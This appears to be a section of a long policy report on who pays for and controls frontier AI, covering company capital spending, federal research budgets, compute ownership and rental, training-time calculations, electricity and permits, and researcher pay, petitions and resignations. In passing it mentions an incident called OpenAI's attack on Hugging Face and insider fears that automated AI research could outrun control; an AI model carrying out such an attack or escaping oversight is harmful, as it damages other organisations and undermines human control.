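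Shareholders can also object to the spending, as some did in October. Alphabet's shares lost almost 13% in a day, or about $500 billion in value, after it reported its results. Amazon's fell by roughly 7%. AI spending may not have been the only cause, since Google's search business had also grown more slowly than analysts expected and Amazon had missed its forecasts. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% because of its cloud growth, despite its own very large spending. Investors appear willing to pay for data centres as long as revenue follows quickly.

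None of the four had cut its plans for lack of money by the end of October. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and Hood said demand still exceeded supply. Under the minimum rule, Microsoft's scarce inputs were buildings and chips. Amazon may be the first of the four for which money becomes the scarce input.

Slowing down will be awkward for companies that have already committed to future spending. By the end of September, Google had promised $924 billion in future purchases, more than four times its capital expenditure for 2026, and owed another $152 billion on leases that had not begun and other obligations. These contracts secure scarce supplies, but the company has to pay even if customers lose interest or a government makes it slow down.

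### What Congress will pay for

The main American public programme funding AI research is the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Energy Department to speed up science with AI. The White House announced it in November 2025 without a defined budget. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it (Dahlkamp, 2026, *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*). The agencies chose 278 projects from over 5,000 applications.

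Little of this appears to be new money. Kratsios told a House committee that it would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. A biologist who wins a Genesis grant may therefore receive funds that would otherwise have gone to another scientist. The money pays for research awards, datasets and facilities.

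Genesis's $5 billion is about 0.7% of $730 billion, the midpoint of the four companies' spending forecast. At about $2 billion a day, they would spend that much in two and a half days. The comparison is rough. Amazon's total also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (IEEE ComSoc, 2025) forecast that roughly 75% of big cloud companies' capital expenditure would be tied directly to AI. Applying that share to the $730 billion leaves about $550 billion and raises the ratio to 0.9%. If the agencies spread their $5 billion over several years, the ratio for any single year is lower.

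Genesis helps scientists use AI and does not train frontier models, while the companies build mainly for paying customers. The 0.7% covers only Genesis. The government also buys AI for its armed forces outside the programme, so its total spending on AI is higher. The figure also doesn't show how much the government could afford. The administration's defence request for 2027 alone was $1.5 trillion, about twice what the four companies plan to invest.

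That request came out in April, and Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* compares it with the final budget for 2026. Defence spending would rise by 42%. The budget of NSF, which funds much of the basic computer science in American universities, would fall by 54.7%, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. The administration told NSF to favour AI and quantum research, but would also cut its funding for both fields. The Energy Department's Office of Science, which is to support the computing platform for Genesis, would lose 15% of its budget. The request would also move infrastructure and climate funds from the Biden years to a new Office of AI and Quantum, and $1.2 billion of that money would go to running and upgrading supercomputers at two national laboratories.

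A president's request has no force until Congress acts on it, and Congress rejected similar cuts the year before. More than $400 billion of the defence request depends on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that can pass the Senate by a simple majority but must also pass the House, where the Democrats take control in January. The Senate's appropriations committee approved $8.8 billion for NSF, slightly more than it has now, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, but the bill is not yet law.

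Congress has enacted a stopgap, which passed on 1 September, a month before the new financial year began (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). It runs to 11 December and, with some exceptions, holds agencies at their current funding level, or about $8.75 billion a year for NSF. On 8 December the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee proposed extending it to 19 March 2027 (Smith 2026, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*). Congress has so far adopted neither the cut to science nor the rise in defence, and the new Congress will probably have to decide on both.

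A research agency that knows its budget for only three months at a time can hardly sign the kind of contract that Google does. Even after Congress appropriates money, the administration may not release it. At the July hearing, members of Congress asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration had held up, and he said he did not know the details.

### Grants and donors

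The 2027 request would have meant far fewer grants for researchers outside the firms. The administration estimated that NSF would make 2,900 awards, down from 7,400 in 2025, and that the application success rate would fall from 19% to 8%. Researchers would then have to write an average of twelve or thirteen proposals for each one that succeeds, up from about five.

The grants are small by industry standards. NSF's main research account, about $7.2 billion, divided by 7,400 awards comes to $970,000 each. The typical grant is well below that, because the account also pays for telescopes, ships and other shared facilities. Private donors often give even less. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety, has a median grant of $25,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*, a machine-compiled reference whose numbers are approximate. Anthropic rents 325,000 chips from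 SpaceX at about $3,850 per chip per month. At that price, $25,000 rents six chips for a month and $970,000 rents about 250.

Some useful research needs no chips. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes an institute of about fourteen scholars, at roughly $12 million a year, to do for AI what RAND, the research organisation, did for nuclear strategy during the Cold War. It would study incentives and institutions without needing access to anyone's models. The four cloud companies spend $12 million in about nine minutes. The proposed institute still needs a founder, which suggests that the lack of anyone with a reason to pay for it is a bigger obstacle than the amount.

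Money also comes with conditions. In May, the White House budget office proposed a rule that critics say would let political appointees, rather than expert reviewers, decide which proposals get federal grants. Kratsios defended the change, saying too few grants now support groundbreaking ideas. Thousands of scientists objected, including several Nobel laureates, and Congress used the stopgap to block the rule until the stopgap expires. Researchers can seek support from AI firms instead, but they may then depend on a company they are studying.

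CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* argues that firms could not take over the research that the government stops funding, because companies rarely pay for research without a foreseeable product. It adds that early public money tends to attract private money later, so cutting public funding would reduce private funding too. This argument is harder to make for AI than for most fields, since Google researchers invented the transformer. It is stronger for work that no firm profits from, such as independent tests of a firm's models.

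### Who could pay for a much larger step

Google's first transformer model cost less than $1,000 in 2017, and its Gemini Ultra model cost almost $200 million in 2023, according to Stanford HAI (2024). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by 3.5 a year since 2020, or by 2.4 a year since 2016. At either rate, a single run should cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The cluster of chips for such a run typically costs around ten times as much as the run itself, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

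The RAND paper *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025) maps possible futures by who pays for training. It starts from two positions. Some people hold that AI offers world-changing gains, and large advantages to whoever is first, but only if governments coordinate national and even global resources to pay for it. Others think private firms may well raise the money by themselves. An older RAND work, *AI and Geopolitics*, includes a scenario close to the first position, in which governments take over development from companies. Other states then start their own programmes for fear of falling behind, and the economies of countries that cannot afford one suffer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an arrangement between the two positions, in which the United States and its allies pool public and private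 money to build shared clusters.

One argument for state funding is that a firm's investors will pay only for gains the firm can capture as revenue. If a far more capable model would mostly benefit the public or a country's security, they will invest less than the total benefit would justify. A state can also wait longer for a return, or do without one.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that a US national project could train a model with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4 by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the trend. They assumed it would spend the same share of national income as the Apollo programme did at its peak, or about $244 billion a year. But they also found that American buyers were already on course to spend about that much on AI hardware. Much of the project's advantage came from putting everyone's chips under one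 organisation, which alone would give the largest project four or five times the compute, worth about a year of progress.

Since then, the four companies have planned investment for 2026 that is three times the Apollo-sized budget. Much of that investment is abroad or serves ordinary customers, so the two figures do not measure the same thing. Still, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) describes private AI infrastructure as planned on a scale once reserved for war or national reconstruction, and it is now hard to argue that only a state could find hundreds of billions of dollars.

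One might reply that the next step will cost trillions. Suppose a run costs C today and the cost multiplies by g each year. A sponsor who can afford B for a single run keeps up for

t = ln(B/C) / ln g

years. A sponsor with k times as much money keeps up for only ln k / ln g years longer. Ten times the budget therefore buys 1.8 extra years if costs multiply by 3.5 a year, and 2.6 years if they multiply by 2.4. Starting from $1 billion in 2027, a single run would use up the whole Apollo-sized budget by 2031 at the faster rate and by 2033 at the slower one. This ignores the cost of building the cluster.

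At such rates, a state can keep spending for at most a few years after private investors stop. Bruegel (2024) reached a similar view by another route, warning that AI investment on its existing trend would become unaffordable within a decade and asking how much productivity growth could keep pace with it. Private investors can go on paying if AI raises output, and therefore revenue, fast enough. If it doesn't, a state that continues alone is buying models whose economic value investors already doubt, and it would need a military reason or a long horizon to justify the expense.

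A few years might matter a great deal in a race. Growth may also slow before money runs out, since *Sovereign by necessity?* reports signs that power and data, as well as capital, are replacing the supply of chips as the limit. Following the leaders is much cheaper than keeping up with them. The same paper estimates that a developer in 2026 could spend under $10 million to match a model that cost tens of millions to train three years earlier, so a government that wants useful AI, but not the very best, doesn't need an Apollo-sized budget.

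Evidence from 2026 suggests that the market can fund the next step as long as investors stay confident. The state's financial advantage is that it could keep building if they all lost confidence at once and private lenders withdrew. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that an AI provider could become too big to fail, meaning that its collapse would do so much damage that the government would have to rescue it. Taxpayers would then bear part of the risk of the private build-out without Congress having voted for it, and the government would find it harder to regulate a company it could not let fail.

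## Chips, data centres and electricity

A government that wanted to keep building frontier AI after private investors withdrew would need money, but also chips and data centres, most of which firms own. Using a database of large AI clusters (groups of linked chips), Epoch AI estimated that the private sector's share of their computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The computing power of public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, and that of private clusters by a factor of 2.7. If both rates held for another year, the private share would be about 86% in 2026. Some of the largest planned sites, such as a campus in Abu Dhabi, are joint public and private projects and fit neither category.

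### Who owns compute and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All of them except Meta rent compute to outsiders. The estimate comes from *AI Chip Owners*, which starts with chip makers' sales. It converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds, then assigns the chips to buyers using company filings, analysts' estimates and press reports. The method misses chips smuggled into China and may attribute a data centre with several owners to just one of them.

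That count stops at the end of 2025, and later ones will be harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted every TPU, the AI chip that Google designs, as Google's. But in 2026 Google's partner Broadcom began supplying TPUs for outside customers such as Anthropic. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Ownership is a poor guide to which developer uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025, each with a range that Epoch AI considers 90% likely to contain the true figure.

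| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure has the best public evidence because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated how many chips that much power could run, assuming that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) checked the result against press reports that OpenAI had spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which would rent a similar number of chips at plausible hourly prices. Google and Meta don't disclose how they divide their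 chips between frontier models and other work, such as choosing advertisements, so their ranges are wider.

These figures are now well out of date. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW of capacity each by the end of the year. Because new chips do more work per watt, Epoch AI took those forecasts to imply roughly a fourfold rise in computing power, which would bring OpenAI to about 7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster than OpenAI's and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

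This pace cannot last long. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share will reach 84% after five years (20% × (4/3)^5). The world's total grew by only 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026, and at that rate the two would need all of it in less than four years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip makers and data-centre builders expanded the world's supply.

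### Renting from a supplier, investor and rival

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Renting lets a young company use machines it could not afford to buy, but the supplier can raise the price, serve other customers first or let the contract lapse. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Compute is scarce enough that Anthropic schedules its training around its customers' busiest hours, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

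Anthropic's largest contracts commit it to paying Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to the filing for its share sale, as reported by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. The total would cover about seven years of compute at its third-quarter spending rate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. If they did, Anthropic would still have to pay the cloud companies.

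Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, a competitor, is much looser. It runs to May 2029, but either side may end it on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison quotes. It covers part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of the compute that Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

Amazon has more to lose from a dispute with Anthropic. It had invested around $8 billion in the company by early 2026, and in April it valued that stake at $74.2 billion, according to Fortune (2026). It has since invested another $5 billion and may invest up to $20 billion more. Its shares carry no votes, so it has more influence over Anthropic as a supplier than as a shareholder. But if Amazon cut off a customer of this size, it would damage its own investment and have to find another customer for expensive data centres.

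Anthropic also protects itself by running its models on three families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this range of suppliers gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller developer has. The protection is only partial when all the suppliers are short of capacity at once, because none can then replace what another withdraws.

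Anthropic is now trying to depend less on cloud providers. It intends to establish data centres of its own, and its planned spending on compute could reach $567 billion, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced how an earlier part of this programme works. A company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. Lenders who have the guarantee and are repaid first accept 5.75% interest on the largest part of the loan, $24 billion, while those without the guarantee want 8.5%. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year.

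If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the chips to be sold. Google has a similar role in five data centres that the firm Fluidstack is renting for Anthropic, and can take over the lease at one of them if Fluidstack defaults. Anthropic therefore gets machines outside the ordinary cloud market, but its suppliers have a claim on them if it fails, and one of those suppliers, Google, also trains a competing model.

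### How long a training run takes

The time needed to train a model is

time = C/(N·p·u)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations the training requires, N the number of chips, p the peak speed of each chip and u the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.

The largest training run with a published estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. With u = 0.4, a cluster of 1,000 such chips would need

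5 × 10^26 / (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^9 seconds

or about 40 years. With 100,000 chips, the same run takes 145 days.

The estimate for Grok 4 is uncertain because it relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Newer models have probably needed more compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, speculated that Anthropic used around 10^27 operations to train Claude Mythos, a 2026 model. He based this guess on the company's total compute, and it fits the longer trend.

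Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) lists purchases of 600 H100s by the University of Texas at Austin, 384 by Harvard and 300 by Princeton. These purchases put the three among the best-equipped universities in the world at the time. Academics who have any such chips typically have between one and eight. The table applies the formula to the three university clusters and two of xAI's, treating every chip as an H100.

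| Cluster | Chips | Time for 5 × 10^26 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-equipped academic | 8 | 5,000 years | 9,900 years |
| Princeton | 300 | 132 years | 264 years |
| Harvard | 384 | 103 years | 206 years |
| UT Austin | 600 | 66 years | 132 years |
| xAI in 2024 | 100,000 | 145 days | 289 days |
| Colossus 2 in August 2026 | 1,112,000 | 13 days | 26 days |

Universities have bought more chips since 2024, but a cluster ten times the size of the one in Austin would still need 13 years for the larger run. The formula also understates how long small clusters would take to develop a model, because it covers only the final run, which is a small part of the computing involved.

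Nobody would start a run of 132 years, since better chips would overtake it. Suppose the university in Austin waits s years and then buys a new cluster for the same money. Epoch AI puts the historical improvement in AI chips at about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. The total time is then

s + 132/1.3^s

which is smallest when s is about 13.5. The run itself then takes 3.8 years, so the university would match a model from 2026 in about 2043. Better algorithms would bring that date forward. The best length for the run, 1/ln 1.3 = 3.8 years, does not depend on the size of the model, and faster progress makes it shorter. Epoch AI uses similar reasoning to estimate the longest run worth attempting. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that source of growth may end around 2027. Developers would then have to add chips faster or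 link more clusters to keep up the same pace.

In 90 days, the Austin cluster can perform about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, roughly a five-hundredth of the estimate for Mythos. That is enough for much research on smaller models, but not for a university to check how a frontier model's behaviour depends on its training, because that would mean training such a model more than once.

### Public computers

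Governments can supply compute to people outside the firms in two main ways, by building their own machines or by sharing out time on machines that others run.

The largest public machines in the United States belong to the Energy Department's national laboratories. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore in California, has about 44,500 processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 for this purpose. By the formula above, it could perform 10^27 operations in about 1.8 years if it did nothing else, but the department built it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. In October 2025 the department announced that it would work with Nvidia and Oracle to build a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. A machine of that size could train a model like Mythos in well under a year. The government would still buy its chips from Nvidia, like everyone else, and rely on Oracle,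 a cloud company, to help install them.

Academics can apply for computing time through the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot in January 2024. It combines time on public supercomputers with cloud credits and other help donated by firms. The task force that designed the resource had proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, or about $433 million a year. Anthropic also spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending that much every four days.

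The managers of a shared computing resource also have to choose between many small projects and a few large ones. If they divided 10,000 chips equally among 500 research groups, each would have 20, which is more than most academics have now but far too few to train a model near the frontier. If they gave all 10,000 to one group, a training run of 10^27 operations would still take almost eight years. A resource of this size can support independent research on smaller models and run open-weight models that firms have already trained. To produce its own frontier model, a government would have to concentrate far more compute in one project and turn most applicants away.

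### Land, permits and electricity

Governments have more influence over where private data centres go and how soon they open. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, to offer to companies for AI data centres and power plants. Developers who build on federal land avoid some negotiations with private owners and local planners. They still need electricity, and in most of the country utilities and state regulators make the decisions about supplying it.

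Electricity fixes how many chips a site can run. Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in August 2026, with 946 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. That is about 850 watts per H100-equivalent. If P is the power available and w the power each chip needs, then N = P/w, and the training time becomes

time = C·w/(P·p·u)

With 100 MW, a developer can run about 118,000 H100-equivalents and complete 10^27 operations in 246 days. Doubling the power to 200 MW halves the time. An official who approves or delays a grid connection therefore in effect sets the pace of work at the site, even if AI appears nowhere in the application.

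Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW to run, including cooling and other equipment. Its *AI data centers* compares AI's power consumption to that of New York state. OpenAI alone expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, at least a third of that 30 GW. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, but a new transmission line can take a decade to plan and build.

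Some developers get around the delay by buying or renting sites that already have power. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, three of the firms behind the data centres that Fluidstack rents for Anthropic, began as bitcoin miners and had already secured large grid connections. By dealing with several such firms at once, Anthropic and Fluidstack can get five sites totalling 1.43 GW without waiting for one company to develop them all. Developers can also generate electricity at or near the site. For Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there.

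Neither method creates much new supply for the industry as a whole. The number of former bitcoin mines is limited, and turbines need permits and produce the pollution that angered xAI's neighbours in Memphis. Contracts therefore overstate the capacity developers will have. The Morningstar analyst distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that has power and permits and is running, and an interviewer in the same discussion cited reports that less new capacity would open in the next year than the industry had expected. Microsoft's late deliveries, which made it lower its spending forecast in October, are consistent with those reports.

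Epoch AI uses Anthropic's loans to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The evidence is good but limited. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion to a programme announced when the company had less than $9 billion in annual revenue, but they did so largely because richer companies backed the loans, and before share prices fell in the autumn. If Epoch AI is right, more money will mostly raise the price of sites that already have power.

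Local opposition can hinder a data centre even when it has money and federal support. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the land for a large data centre linked to Amazon, after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. The developer continued the project outside the city limits. By 2026 such disputes had become a national issue. The New York Times, quoted in the chip industry newsletter *Weekly*, described a growing movement against data centres before the midterm elections. Residents have practical reasons to object. They live with the noise and pollution and may pay higher electricity bills, while most of the profit and many of the users are elsewhere.

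A developer can answer some of these objections by paying for its own power supply, using less water or sharing tax revenue with the town. Each of these measures costs little compared with the chips. Colossus 2 cost an estimated $35.8 billion. Another 1% spent on the neighbours would be $358 million, and a year's delay to a site of this size would probably cost its owner much more.

A public project would meet the same obstacles. A national laboratory with 100,000 chips would draw on the same regional grid as a private data centre, and its neighbours would have the same reasons to worry about their electricity bills. The federal government can shorten its own environmental reviews and lend its land, but it cannot end a shortage of transformers or trained electricians by decree. A company refused by one town can also move to another county or country more easily than the government can, because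 the officials who approved a public project have to face the same voters again.

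## Skilled people

Unlike the chips a frontier developer can own, the people who know how to use them can quit, refuse a task or talk to reporters. They are scarce enough that their employers have to take that possibility seriously.

### What each employer offers

The best evidence on pay comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its staff costs before selling shares. The company spent $1.7 billion on employees in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per person per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is nearly $1.3 million a year, averaged over all 5,300 staff, not just the researchers. Stock made up $1.1 billion of the quarterly total (Yang, 2026, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*), so salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll tax came to about $450,000 per person a year.

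OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee when it had a staff of roughly 4,000, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. That was about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before going public. OpenAI also gave some researchers and engineers one-time bonuses of several million dollars, CTech reports. Meta recruited one researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and the researcher left after a year.

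The US government cannot pay nearly as much. Its main pay scale stops at $197,200, according to a 2026 table from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Senior scientific posts pay at most $228,000, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026). Computer science professors at American research universities mostly earn between $100,000 and $250,000 for a nine-month academic year, and some add consulting fees.

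| | Frontier developer | US federal agency | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay | about $1.3 million on average at Anthropic | up to $197,200, or $228,000 in senior scientific posts | roughly $100,000–250,000 for a professor |
| Compute | the largest clusters in the world | varies, from almost nothing to a national laboratory's supercomputer | typically one to eight advanced chips, for those who have any |
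| Publication | the company decides | the agency decides, and some work is secret | the researcher decides |
| Foreign recruits | company can sponsor a visa | mostly ineligible | university can sponsor a visa |

Universities cannot match companies' pay or compute, but they offer the most freedom. Fortune (2024) reported that when Miles Brundage, a policy adviser, left OpenAI in 2024, he complained of increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research. He also thought people would take his warnings more seriously if he did not work for the industry. A government post appeals for a different reason, because an official can examine several companies' models or help write rules that bind every company.

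Cost does not explain the federal pay ceiling well. Paying a hundred researchers Anthropic's average pay would cost about $128 million a year, slightly more than Anthropic spends on compute in a day. Congress already lets bank regulators and doctors at veterans' hospitals earn more than the general scale allows, and it could do the same for AI specialists. Politics is a more likely obstacle, because a government researcher earning $1.3 million would make more than three times as much as the president.

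### Slow hiring and citizenship rules

US federal agencies take about a hundred days on average to fill a post, and a top-secret clearance can add many months. A candidate with an offer from an AI developer is unlikely to wait that long. Most civil service jobs and nearly all clearances are also open only to US citizens. More than half of new US doctorates in computer science go to students on temporary visas, whom the government cannot normally hire at any salary.

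Firms and universities can hire skilled workers from abroad, but immigration rules make this more costly. In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, when the worker is abroad. Anthropic spends that much on an average employee in a month, but for a university it is most of a junior professor's annual salary. Universities are exempt from the lottery that companies must enter for these visas. A worker on an H-1B who quits usually has only 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country, so resigning on principle is much riskier for a foreigner than for a citizen.

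The government has tried a few remedies. In December 2025 the personnel office announced the Tech Force, which set out to recruit about 1,000 technologists for up to two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Its private partners agreed to consider the recruits for jobs afterwards. That prospect makes a low federal salary easier to accept, but agencies lose people soon after they have learned how government works. Since 15 October 2026, agencies have been able to share lists of job candidates, according to PolicyRisk's *January 2026 Pay Schedules*, a summary of federal rules. This helps with the hundred days but doesn't change pay or the citizenship rules.

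In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, far more than most British civil servants earn. This is still well below Anthropic's cash pay alone, so the institute depends on recruits who value the work enough to accept less. A small testing body needs only dozens of such people, but a government that wanted to build its own frontier model would need far more and would have to hire them from the firms.

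### Universities train everyone else's staff

Developers mostly hire people who have already learned mathematics and experimental design at university, largely at public expense. Most new AI PhDs go to industry. Yoshua Bengio (2026), a Montreal professor whose work helped create modern AI, addressed an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Many of these researchers now work at frontier developers.

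A rough calculation suggests that enough professors will remain to teach the next generation, even as firms hire most new PhDs. A professor who graduates one doctoral student every two years for 30 years trains 15. The number of professors holds steady if one of those 15, about 7%, becomes a professor, and about 30% of new PhDs still do not go into industry. Maintaining the quality of teaching is harder, because firms can outbid universities for the strongest candidates and professors have trouble teaching the unpublished know-how of training large models.

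Public money matters more to the supply of skilled people than to data centres. Research grants pay the stipends of many doctoral students, who take about five years to finish. If Congress accepted the administration's proposed cut to the National Science Foundation, the number of recruits available to firms would fall only around the end of the decade. No single company has much reason to replace the lost funding, because its rivals could hire the students it paid for.

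### Acting together

OpenAI's staff showed their collective power in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, and Altman soon returned. Besides loyalty, the employees had a financial motive, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. The board's grievances included a concern that the company was selling advances before it understood the consequences. Staff leverage therefore supports whatever most of the staff want, which isn't necessarily caution.

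In 2026 employees used petitions more than threats. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees at the two companies urged them to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Another petition, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison.

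The signatories wrote that companies might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing this development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this allowed people to sign if they agreed on the need to prepare but disagreed on whether it was time to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, found the letter too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

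On the first evening, the signatories included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, while SpaceX was notably absent. These shares are approximate because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. They probably understate support among researchers, since the organisers seem to have focused on senior people.

Signing the letter took little courage at Anthropic or OpenAI, because both companies endorsed it and Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had also signed. The letter is good evidence that many insiders expect research to speed up and fear the consequences, but much weaker evidence of whether they could make an unwilling employer change course. An earlier letter, "A Right to Warn" (2024), was a harder test of that. "A Right to Warn" asked the companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risk and to support a culture of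 open criticism. The Hill reported that only 13 current and former employees signed it, six of them anonymously.

### Resigning, and Bengio's call to leave

Employees who can't change a company from within can leave it. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in early September 2026, accusing AI companies of rushing to build self-improving systems without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that others had resigned with similar warnings, but this time key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Anthropic had also dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models, according to *'They're playing with our lives'* (The Straits Times, 2026).

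Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, much as in the race model. Benton thinks luck is part of why Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. He was about to join METR to evaluate companies' systems from outside.

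It is hard to tell how much these departures achieved. Amodei published his call for a slower pace three days after the news of Coxon's resignation, but he gave other reasons, and OpenAI was already asking for a slowdown on the day the news broke. The resignations may have had more effect on the public, who learned that insiders were alarmed enough to quit.

On 8 October, Bengio urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He had once told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would fix them in time, which he now regards as motivated reasoning. He thinks safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. His alternative is LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million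 to it. With nothing left for chips, $200 million would pay about 156 people for a year at Anthropic's average cost per employee, or 800 people at $250,000 each.

The main reply to Bengio, which he partly grants, is that people inside have far more information and resources than anyone outside. They also sometimes prevail. OpenAI's researchers reportedly raised the worries that led it to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. If they had all left the year before, the people testing that model might have cared less about what they found. Coxon describes a weaker motive for staying. He told Time magazine that many colleagues had accepted that the race would happen and just tried to do their own part safely.

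The right advice depends on the researcher's job. A researcher who can delay a release, or who sees test results that nobody else sees, gives up much more influence by leaving than one whose work mostly helps a model reach customers sooner. Bengio's advice also works better if many people take it together, because a company can replace one researcher but would struggle to replace a whole team at short notice.

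### Shares, secrecy and dismissal

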